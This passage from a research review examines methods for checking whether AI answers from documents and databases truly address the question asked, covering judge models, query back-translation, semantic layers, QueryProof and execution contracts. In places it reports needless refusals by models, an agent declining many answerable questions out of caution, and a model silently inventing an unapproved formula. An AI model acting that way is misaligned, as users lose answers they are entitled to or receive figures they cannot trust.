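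This step is harder when the answer is a number. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a question with that answer. The models were usually slightly better at writing questions than at answering them when the answer was a name or title, but much worse when it was a number, by more than 80 percentage points for some models. For example, when asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" The sum is 77, which GPT-4 gave when asked its own question.

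Those models are now old, and the task was harder than the one in RAGAS, which gives the model the whole reply. A reply like "There were 5 purchases in March" contains almost everything needed to reconstruct the question. But many data systems reply with only "5", and nobody could reconstruct the owner's question from that.

Some versions add a rule for evasive replies. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* describes a score that drops to 0 if the model flags every attempt as noncommittal. This should catch "I don't know", but not the March reply, which is definite.

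### Joining the question to the answer

Instead of rebuilding the question, software can merge it with the answer and test whether the source supports the result. This is how AutoAIS, the automatic check in the study of attributed question answering, handled short answers. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, had examined the method in detail a year earlier. Their system has three parts:

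1. A converter merges the question and answer into one statement.
2. A second model rewrites the sentence that contains the answer, so that it makes sense without the rest of the document.
3. An entailment model decides whether the rewritten sentence establishes the merged statement.

For example, a user asks who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, and the system answers "Ted Danson". The merged statement is "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". The source sentence says that Danson plays Michael, who introduces the heroine to a heaven-like utopia. It doesn't say that Michael is the bad guy, so the check rejects the correct answer. The statement "Ted Danson plays Michael" would have passed an ordinary citation check.

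The researchers tested the method on a set of questions, some of which the given passage cannot answer. It rejected 78.5% of the answers to the unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the rest. A company using the method this way would let through about a fifth of the answers it should stop and reject more than a sixth of the correct ones.

It worked better when combined with the answering model's own confidence and with training on question-answering data. Among the 20% of answers that each method was most confident about, across five sets of questions, a score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 81.6 to 87.1.

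The converter can defeat the check by dropping part of the question. When asked how old the vice president of the United States was, the system answered "Mike Pence", and the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That statement was true when the question was asked, and a source could easily support it, but it left out the request for an age. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the method as a way to check whether the question "was answered properly". The method can do this only if the merged statement keeps everything the question asked for.

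Chen, Choi and Durrett found such failures in only 7 of the 300 errors they examined by hand. But their system gave short answers taken word for word from a text, which are easy to combine with a question to form a statement. "There were 5 purchases in March" is already a statement, so a converter might well leave it unchanged, and the check would again be an ordinary citation check. If the converter instead wrote "5 customers bought from us in March", a checker with access to the orders would reject it.

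The study also left out questions whose answers came from tables, because they did not suit the method. Its accuracy figures therefore can't be applied to answers from databases.

### Listing what the answer must contain

A checker can also split the question into parts and test the answer for each one. The owner's question has four parts: a number, different customers, purchases from this shop, and March. "There were 5 purchases in March" gives a number and the month but doesn't mention customers, so it fails. "5 customers bought in March" appears to cover every part, so a checker that reads only the reply would pass it.

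Some parts of an answer matter more than others. Daitx and Amar used a rubric with three grades for questions about studying abroad. If a student asks which documents a study permit requires, an answer that leaves out proof of funds is partial, while one that leaves out the passport is wrong. An answer that adds material on housing can also lose marks. Someone has to set these rules before grading, and rules written for visa questions don't help grade answers about sales.

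It is easy to write a list that looks complete but isn't. The PV-SQL rule checked a query for "2023" but did not distinguish order dates from shipping dates. A rubric for the owner that lists only "number of customers" would have the same weakness if some customers hold several accounts.

People can avoid writing a rubric for each question by writing a good answer and having a judge model compare the system's answer with it. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *GaRAGe*, did this for 2,366 questions about web pages and private documents. GPT-4o first judged whether each reply addressed the request, using the human answer as a guide. It then judged separately whether the supplied passages supported every sentence. These are some of the results:

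| Model | Addressed the request | Fully supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 84.9% | 81.1% | 70.5% |
| Nova Pro | 87.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 62.9% | 59.3% |
| Nova Lite | 80.2% | 61.1% | 49.3% |

About 11% of Gemini's replies were fully supported but had a major fault in how they addressed the request. Across all models, this share ranged from 3.5% to 11.8%. In the FACTS Grounding benchmark, a reply counted as faulty only if three judges, who had no reference answer, all rejected it. The highest share there was 2.9%. The two tests used different questions, so the lack of a reference answer may explain only part of the difference. Some of the faulty replies may also have been needless refusals, which contain no claims for a source to support.

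Oro, Granata and colleagues (2024) likewise found that scores based on a reference answer agreed moderately with human judgement, while scores without one still matched it less well. But reference answers are expensive, and the questions users ask don't come with them. The company that supplied the annotators for GaRAGe quoted $9.65 per question, which included labelling the passages.

### Translating the query back into words

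When the answer comes from a database, the query is an exact record of what the system computed. A model can translate the query into plain language, and the user or another model can compare the translation with the question. Unlike a check of the reply alone, this can expose a false label. For example, the query shows that the 5 is a count of orders, even if the reply calls it something else.

The translation has to be more precise than people normally are. These three queries all run on the table of March orders:

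| What the query counts | Result | Exact translation | Loose translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNT(\*) | 5 | the number of orders in March | the number of orders in March |
| COUNT(customer_id) | 5 | the number of March orders with a customer recorded | the number of customers in March |
| COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) | 3 | the number of different customers with an order in March | the number of customers in March |

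COUNT(customer_id) counts every row in which that column is not empty. The second query looks right when this is loosely translated as counting customers. A model may be even more likely to translate the query loosely if its input includes the owner's question or the name "customers" on the result.

Translating a query into ordinary language can also hide which interpretation it uses. Both ways of averaging film rentals could be translated as "the average rental price per day", which matches the user's request word for word. A query that returns only one of two tied products could be translated as "the best-selling product". In each case, the comparison shows no difference because the translation is ambiguous, even though the query is not.

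Current models can probably translate queries into plain English accurately when asked to be exact, since the interpretations they stated in the SpecBridge test almost always matched their SQL. But an exact translation describes columns by their names. In the example of the 213 sites, the faulty query would be translated as "the number of sites whose location column says Ohio". That seems to match the question, and only someone who knew that the organisation had stopped filling in the column would object.

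### Asking a judge model

The most flexible method is to give a judge model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer addresses the question. Early systems trained small models for this. In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues (2023) trained separate judges to assess whether the sources were relevant to the question, whether they supported the answer, and whether the answer was relevant to the question. They used a small set of human labels to correct for the judges' errors. Developers now often prompt a large model instead.

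Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested such judges with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries. The judge receives the source material and chooses the better of the two by a fixed order of priorities. The first is a justified refusal or a real answer, followed by support from the source, completeness and brevity. The judge sees each pair twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and must choose correctly both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

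OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the models tested, at 55.3%. It almost always preferred a real answer to an unnecessary refusal, but it had trouble when both answers were substantive and well supported and one was more complete. To make some of those pairs, the researchers had a model delete parts of a good answer and expand other parts, so that length did not reveal which answer was more complete. The altered answers have the same fault as a reply that covers one part of a question at length and skips another.

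Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee*, then trained judges specifically for answers based on sources. They built 4,000 training pairs. For an answerable question, the better reply addressed the question and had support, while the worse reply either failed to address it or lacked support. Their judges score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Their largest judge reached 75.2% overall, compared with 59.7% for the best general-purpose judge of the same type.

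The results for pairs of answers to questions show where the improvement came from:

| What separates the two answers | o1 (guessing: 25%) | Best general-purpose scorer (guessing: 50%) | Largest RAGferee judge (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refuses to answer | 96.0% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| One rightly refuses to answer | 48.4% | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| One has better support | 84.4% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
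| One is more complete | 48.4% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| One is more concise | 15.3% | 43.5% | 76.5% |

The trained judge was much better at recognising justified refusals and at preferring concise answers, but hardly better at recognising complete ones. On summaries, it was worse at judging completeness than the general-purpose scorer (65.3% against 69.7%). Training on answers that failed to address the question did not produce a judge that reliably detects when part of an answer is missing. o1 scored below chance on concise answers because judges tend to prefer longer ones.

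The rebuilt-question score from RAGAS identified the more complete answer in only 22.4% of the pairs. The test was strict, because a correct result counted only if the score also rated both answers as equally well supported.

Judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. Counting only the verdicts with sound reasons lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the unsound reasons concerned completeness and brevity. Voting among three judges was rarely more accurate than using the best of the three, and asking one judge ten times made little difference. Telling judges exactly which criterion to use helped slightly.

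Newer models are probably better judges, but this benchmark would not show whether they can catch the mistake in the March reply, because none of its pairs compares an answer to the question with an answer to a similar question. The database audit by Numberz.ai's founders comes closer to testing this, since many of its wrong answers measured the wrong thing. A judge was useful in that audit but far from perfect.

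### Politicians who avoid the question

Political interviews are a more direct test of responsiveness, because the replies are often fluent and on topic but do not answer the question. Research on televised interviews found that politicians give explicit answers to 39–46% of questions, compared with 70–89% for other people.

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report on a competition to detect such replies automatically. It built on a dataset from 2024, with 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents. For each pair, the software had to choose one of three labels:

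- *Clear reply*: the answer gives the requested information explicitly.
- *Ambivalent*: it responds in some way but leaves open what the answer is, for example by dodging, speaking generally or answering only in part.
- *Clear non-reply*: the speaker openly declines, claims not to know or asks for clarification.

A second task asked for the specific type of reply, from a list of nine. Both tasks used macro-F1 as the score. For each label, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the software's uses of the label that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the true cases it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average over the *k* labels:

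F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

macro-F1 = (1/k) × Σ F1

Software can't score well on this average by always choosing the most common label. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one entry, reports that 59% of the training examples were ambivalent. Software that called everything ambivalent would be right on 59% of those examples, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.25.

The best system reached 0.89 on the three labels, up from 0.68 for the best baseline from 2024. (One passage of the paper gives 0.85.) On the nine types, no system beat the baseline of 0.68. All five leading systems on the three labels prompted LLMs. The winner first identified the type of reply and then looked up which of the three labels it belonged to, so confusing one kind of dodge with another doesn't change the final label.

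The remaining difficulty is mostly with the middle category, "ambivalent". Annotators almost always agreed when distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When one of the two labels was "ambivalent", agreement fell to between 0.65 and 0.71. The Duluth entry also mainly confused ambivalent replies with clear ones. The competition's scoring accepted either annotator's label when they disagreed, so the 0.89 may overstate how well the software handles disputed replies.

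Rafsan (2026), a competition entrant, tried a conventional classifier, an LLM and a system that treated the task as entailment. The entailment system did best of these, but the competition's leaders did better with LLMs.

These scores are higher than most results for judging relevance, and they show that software can recognise many replies that sound responsive but are not. However, a president who avoids a question usually changes the subject or stays vague, whereas the March reply is short, precise and about the right shop and month. It would probably belong in the ambivalent group as a partial answer, and both people and software make most of their mistakes in that group. "5 customers bought in March" would correctly count as a clear reply, because the competition did not assess whether replies were true.

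### Which failures can each method catch?

Each method's inputs limit which failures it can catch. The table applies the methods to the three failures from the March example: a reply about purchases, a reply that mislabels purchases as customers, and a reply that counts accounts when the owner means firms. The table's entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because the studies above did not test them on these cases.

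| Method | Wrong quantity | False label | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the question | sometimes, but near-identical questions score high | no | no |
| Join question and answer | yes for a bare "5"; a full sentence may pass | yes, if it can see the orders | no |
| List the required parts | yes, if the list says what to count | not from the reply alone | only if the list defines "customer" |
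| Translate the query back | yes, if the translation is exact | yes, if the translation is exact | only if the translation says "accounts" and the owner reads it |
| Ask a judge model | often, but not reliably | only with the query or the orders | can point out the choice, but not settle it |
| Detect evasive replies | possibly, as a partial answer | no | no |

For answers from databases, translating the query back into plain language is the most promising method, because it is the only one in the table that always starts from what the system computed. A judge model that receives the query can compare it with the question directly, without a separate translation. It can also do this for every answer, whereas a user may not read the translation. Both methods need someone to supply the definitions that the column names leave out.

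A better judge would not fix the last column. When the owner counts firms and the system counts accounts, the reply, the query and the orders agree with one another and with the wording of the question, but none of them shows that the owner thinks of B and C as one customer. A judge can flag that "customer" might have two meanings, but determining which one applies requires asking the owner or consulting a definition the shop has already written down.

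## Can the meaning of the question be settled before the number is computed?

An organisation can write down what its terms mean and have the system match each question to one of those definitions before it computes a number. If the shop had already recorded that a customer is a firm, nobody would have to guess what the owner meant by "customer".

Companies usually keep such definitions in a semantic layer, which Dave and colleagues describe as a formal mapping between the terms people use and the database's tables and columns. It lists approved metrics, such as revenue, and limits how a query may join and filter the tables. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, software turns a chosen metric into SQL by fixed rules, so the model never writes the formula. In the other, the definitions are in the model's prompt,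 and the model has to apply them correctly.

### One metric, step by step

Suppose the owner asks, "How many active customers did we have in March?" The March orders are the same as before, and none of them is a test. A second table, *customers*, lists the firm each account belongs to, and accounts B and C belong to the same firm.

Before anyone asks, the owner approves this definition:

| Field | Entry for "active customers" |
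|---|---|
| Meaning | Firms with at least one genuine order in the period |
| Formula | COUNT(DISTINCT customers.firm_id) |
| Permitted tables | orders and customers, joined on customer_id |
| Required filter | orders.is_test = 0 |
| Date column | orders.order_date |

When the question arrives, the system matches "active customers" to this entry. If no entry fits, or if two do, it should ask or decline. Otherwise the model writes a query:

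```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customers.firm_id)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.is_test = 0
  AND orders.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND orders.order_date < '2026-04-01'
```

The result is 2. Before the user sees it, a program compares the query with the definition, which exposes several of the mistakes that number checks miss:

| Change to the query | Result | What the program finds |
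|---|---|---|
| Counts rows | 5 | wrong formula |
| Counts different accounts | 3 | wrong formula |
| Counts newsletter subscribers | 40 | table not permitted |
| Leaves out the filter for test orders | 2 | missing filter |

The last query happens to give the right number today, but it would give a wrong one as soon as somebody entered a test order for a new firm.

This program compares a query with a definition and never uses the owner's question, so if the system had matched "active customers" to an entry for registered customers, a correct query for registered customers would pass. The risk of answering the wrong question has moved to the matching step. This is still an improvement because choosing from a short list of named metrics is easier than choosing among hundreds of columns, and the system can show the user which metric it chose.

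### Definitions in the prompt and definitions enforced

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the simpler form, a document in the prompt. They asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a four-kilobyte description of its measures and conventions. The description raised accuracy from 46–51% to about 68% for all three models. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, but they reported that about a third of the answers were still wrong with the description.

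The system in Pillai's *GROUND* (2026) gives the model the approved definitions and also enforces them by checking each query's formula, joins, filters and access rules. If a query fails, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to fix the query. On invented car-dealer data, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the queries, the system returned the right values for 78 of 82 answerable questions. The same model got 41 right when it had only the definitions of metrics and dimensions.

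When the model was given only definitions, many of its failures involved access rules, which it broke on 35% of the questions. For example, a manager for the West region is allowed to see only western dealers, so when that manager asks "What was service revenue last month?", the question means revenue in the West. A query that uses the approved formula without limiting the region returns a real figure for the wrong set of dealers.

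GROUND got 37 more questions right, but the checks can explain at most 9 of these, because the model had to revise its query on only 9 of the 82 questions. The other gains, at least 28, most likely came from the extra information GROUND gave the model, which included the access rule for each user, the approved joins and conventions for reading dates.

Queries could also pass the checks and still give wrong answers. On a harder set of 40 questions about vehicle-safety complaints, an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, never dropped a required filter or broke an access rule in three runs under GROUND, but only about 25% of its results were right. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, but when asked for a "year-over-year change", which had no approved definition, it invented a formula in all three runs. Pillai's scoring also reuses the system's own checks, so a perfect compliance score means only that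 the queries passed them.

### QueryProof

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, went further and used rules to decide whether to answer. Lee's agent, QueryProof, uses a small model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model proposes which metric a phrase refers to, what the database lacks, and what SQL to run. Rules check each proposal against the definitions and the tables.

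For example, "gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent goes ahead, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user wants. It declines to answer if the database lacks the period or the quantity. After the query runs, more rules check whether the query applied the required filters and period, and whether the result is empty or impossible. If a confidence score is too low, the agent withholds the answer or tries a larger model.

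Lee tested this on 80 tasks about two invented companies. Half had a correct number. The others called for a clarifying question, an abstention or a refusal. The table compares QueryProof with a model of 32 billion parameters that received no definitions and no rules:

| Outcome | QueryProof | Larger model without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 24 | 16 |
| Correct clarification, abstention or refusal | 19 | 8 |
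| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answer to an ambiguous question | 4 | 16 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 9 | 13 |
| Query that failed to run | 0 | 16 |
| Answerable question declined | 12 | 1 |
| Needless request for clarification | 4 | 3 |
| No answer, but not the required response | 8 | 3 |

QueryProof therefore handled 43 tasks correctly. No answerable question got a wrong number, but with only 24 such answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. Users also don't know in advance which questions are answerable, so they would have seen 37 answers without knowing that 13 were to questions that should not have received one.

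QueryProof's clean record also depended on caution, as it gave a number for only 24 of the 40 answerable questions. When Lee switched off the agent's confidence score and its access to a larger model, it gave 26 right numbers and 2 wrong ones, and declined 8 answerable questions instead of 12.

The comparison with the larger model provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because nobody had told that model that the company defines revenue in two ways, so it had no reason to ask. The two systems each got half of the 32 ordinary questions right. A fairer comparison is with the same 7-billion-parameter model with definitions retrieved into its prompt but no rules, which handled 24 of the 80 tasks correctly. This suggests that the rules account for much of the system's success, though Lee did not remove them one at a time to find out which mattered.

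How Lee made the test is a bigger concern. One person designed the databases, questions, definitions, rules, labels and scoring. Before the final run, Lee found five phrases in the agent's synonym list that appeared in none of the development questions but matched all 16 ambiguous test questions. They could only have come from the test set. Lee deleted the phrases and disclosed them, and says that deleting them doesn't undo the exposure.

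The 80 tasks also came from only ten templates. When Lee allowed for this, the margin of error on the 24-point advantage over the larger model included zero. None of the ambiguous test questions involved a choice between two defined metrics, the case QueryProof's main rule for ambiguity handles.

### A contract written before the query

Definitions can't cover every request, so another approach has the model commit to a plan for each question. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, call this plan an execution contract. Their example asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts:

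| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Active non-trial customers |
| Period | Last quarter |
| Tables | customers and revenue, joined on customer_id |
| Filters | status is "active"; account type is not "trial"; revenue date falls in last quarter |
| Grouping | Customer's region |
| Metric | SUM(revenue.amount) divided by COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer_id) |
| Steps | Filter, join, group, compute, sort, take the top region |

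A program can compare the query with these commitments, and a person can read them. But the model writes the contract, so nobody has approved its definition of "active". Here it means that the status column contains "active". A company that uses the word to mean "bought something in the last 90 days" would need a different filter.

The example also leaves the type of join open, which is easy to miss. An ordinary join drops customers with no revenue in the quarter, even though they belong to the stated population. Suppose a region has 100 active customers, of whom 80 spent a total of $8,000 and 20 spent nothing. Revenue per active customer is $80, but a query with an ordinary join would return $100.

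Dutta and Moharir tested contracts on 100 questions from BIRD with Claude Haiku 4.5. A checker compared each trace, the record of what the system computed, with the structure of the reference query. It looked for missing filters, wrong joins and similar faults. The last column below follows from the others by subtraction:

| What the model wrote first | Right answers | Valid traces | Right answer, invalid trace | Wrong answer, valid trace |
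|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the query | 20 | 39 | 11 | 30 |
| A summary of the steps | 22 | 43 | 13 | 34 |
| A contract | 24 | 40 | 11 | 27 |

Around half of the right answers had an invalid trace. Some of those queries may have reached the right result by luck, like the shop's query without the test filter. Others were probably correct, because the checker sometimes rejects a correct query that is written differently. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge they can't separate the two groups.

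The opposite mismatch was more common: with contracts, 27 of the 40 valid traces led to a wrong answer. Dutta and Moharir suggest that such cases may come from ambiguous questions, problems in the data, or reference answers that follow another defensible reading. Whatever the cause, a valid trace was a poor guide to a right answer. In that group, 32.5% of the answers with valid traces were right, compared with 24% of all answers.

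The set-up was deliberately basic, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about current products. A difference of four right answers is also too small to show that contracts help. The checker had the reference query, which it would not have in ordinary use. It could then compare the model's query only with the model's own contract, and both might contain the same misreading. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026), which proposes separate contracts for an agent's plan and its evidence, acknowledges that an agent can choose a permitted plan that answers the wrong question and then report the result faithfully.

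### Better answers or better checks?

An approved definition can help the model write the right query or help a checker reject a wrong one. In the case of the water "used" by a government organisation, the expert's definition changed the answer, but nobody tested whether it would also have helped a checker reject the original answer.

Venkat and Anjali propose turning such definitions into rules for the checker. For that organisation, one rule would require usage questions to be answered from the records of issued stock and limit the storage tables to questions about storage. If a query for a usage question reads the storage tables, the gate can withhold the answer and name the rule. This would work even if all five samples used the same wrong tables.

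To find out where definitions help, they plan an experiment with four conditions:

| | Checker has no definitions | Checker has definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model has no definitions | Baseline | Better checking only |
| Answering model has definitions | Better answering only | Both |

In the "better checking only" condition, the answers are the same as in the baseline, so any improvement must come from the checker. Venkat and Anjali will finalize the rules before using the test questions. They plan to report how many answers are right, how many wrong answers get through the gate, how many right answers it withholds, and how many wrong answers had full agreement.

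They had not run the experiment when they published the plan in October 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. Existing studies give only hints. Richardson's judge of SQL queries improved slightly when it also received BIRD's notes on what terms mean, which resembles the condition in which only the checker has definitions. For the answering side, Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite an older result from BIRD's creators, in which similar notes raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55%. The two studies use different measures and models, so comparing them can't show whether definitions help more with checking or with answering.

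In the "both" condition, if the approved definition is wrong, the model will follow it and the checker will approve the result. The experiment may not expose this weakness.

### Where definitions run out

People write definitions for the questions they expect. Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Context Bank*, measured what happens as questions move away from those. Their "context bank" is a collection of vetted material, mostly example queries, that shows how an organisation computes things. For each test question, the model received the three most similar entries. The table gives the gain in accuracy over having none:

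| Share of the question's logic not found in the bank | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the wording is new | +22.2 points | +20.9 points |
| About a quarter | +12.0 | +13.5 |
| About half | +10.5 | +7.5 |
| About three quarters | +3.0 | −1.0 |

Formal metrics may hold up better than examples, because software can combine an approved formula with a new filter or grouping. But someone also has to write them, and that involves choices. Of the 14 metrics that *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) tests, seven have descriptions that mark an interpretation the underlying manual does not settle.

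A large collection can also contradict itself. Li and colleagues found two entries in BIRD about accounts "eligible for loans". One selects accounts with the type "owner", and the other selects accounts that already have a loan. Both had passed review because reviewers compare each entry with its own question, not with other entries. In a test on 120 questions where either convention was defensible, Gemini matched the reference 66.7% of the time when given examples that followed the reference's convention, and 53.3% when given examples that followed the opposite one. With a mixture it scored 60.8%, barely better than the 58.3% with no examples.

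Definitions change as well. Suppose a shop sells something for $100 in January and refunds $20 in February. January's revenue is $100 if refunds count in the month they occur, and $80 if they count against the original sale. While there are no refunds, a query written for the old rule gives the same number as one written for the new rule, so comparing today's figures won't show that the old query is out of date.

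Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, found 144 cases in which a query did not follow the requested definition. In 63 of them, the query still gave the right number on the current data. They ran each query on eight small invented sets of accounts, designed to include awkward situations such as late refunds. This exposed 137 of the 144 cases and rejected none of the 36 queries that had passed the full set of tests. The method takes the approved definition as given, and the researchers wrote the definitions and test data themselves.

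Matching a question to a definition can fail even when the definitions are good. Lee tested an option that let QueryProof's model pick a metric when a phrase fitted several. On the development questions, this avoided a few needless clarifications but produced four times as many unwarranted answers to ambiguous questions. Lee turned the option off, so the agent asks the user instead.

A system that won't guess what a term means also has to refuse some reasonable questions. In Pillai's test, a request for "customer lifetime value" by dealer got no number because nobody had approved a definition. The shop owner would get the same response to a question about "loyal customers" until someone decided what "loyal" means.
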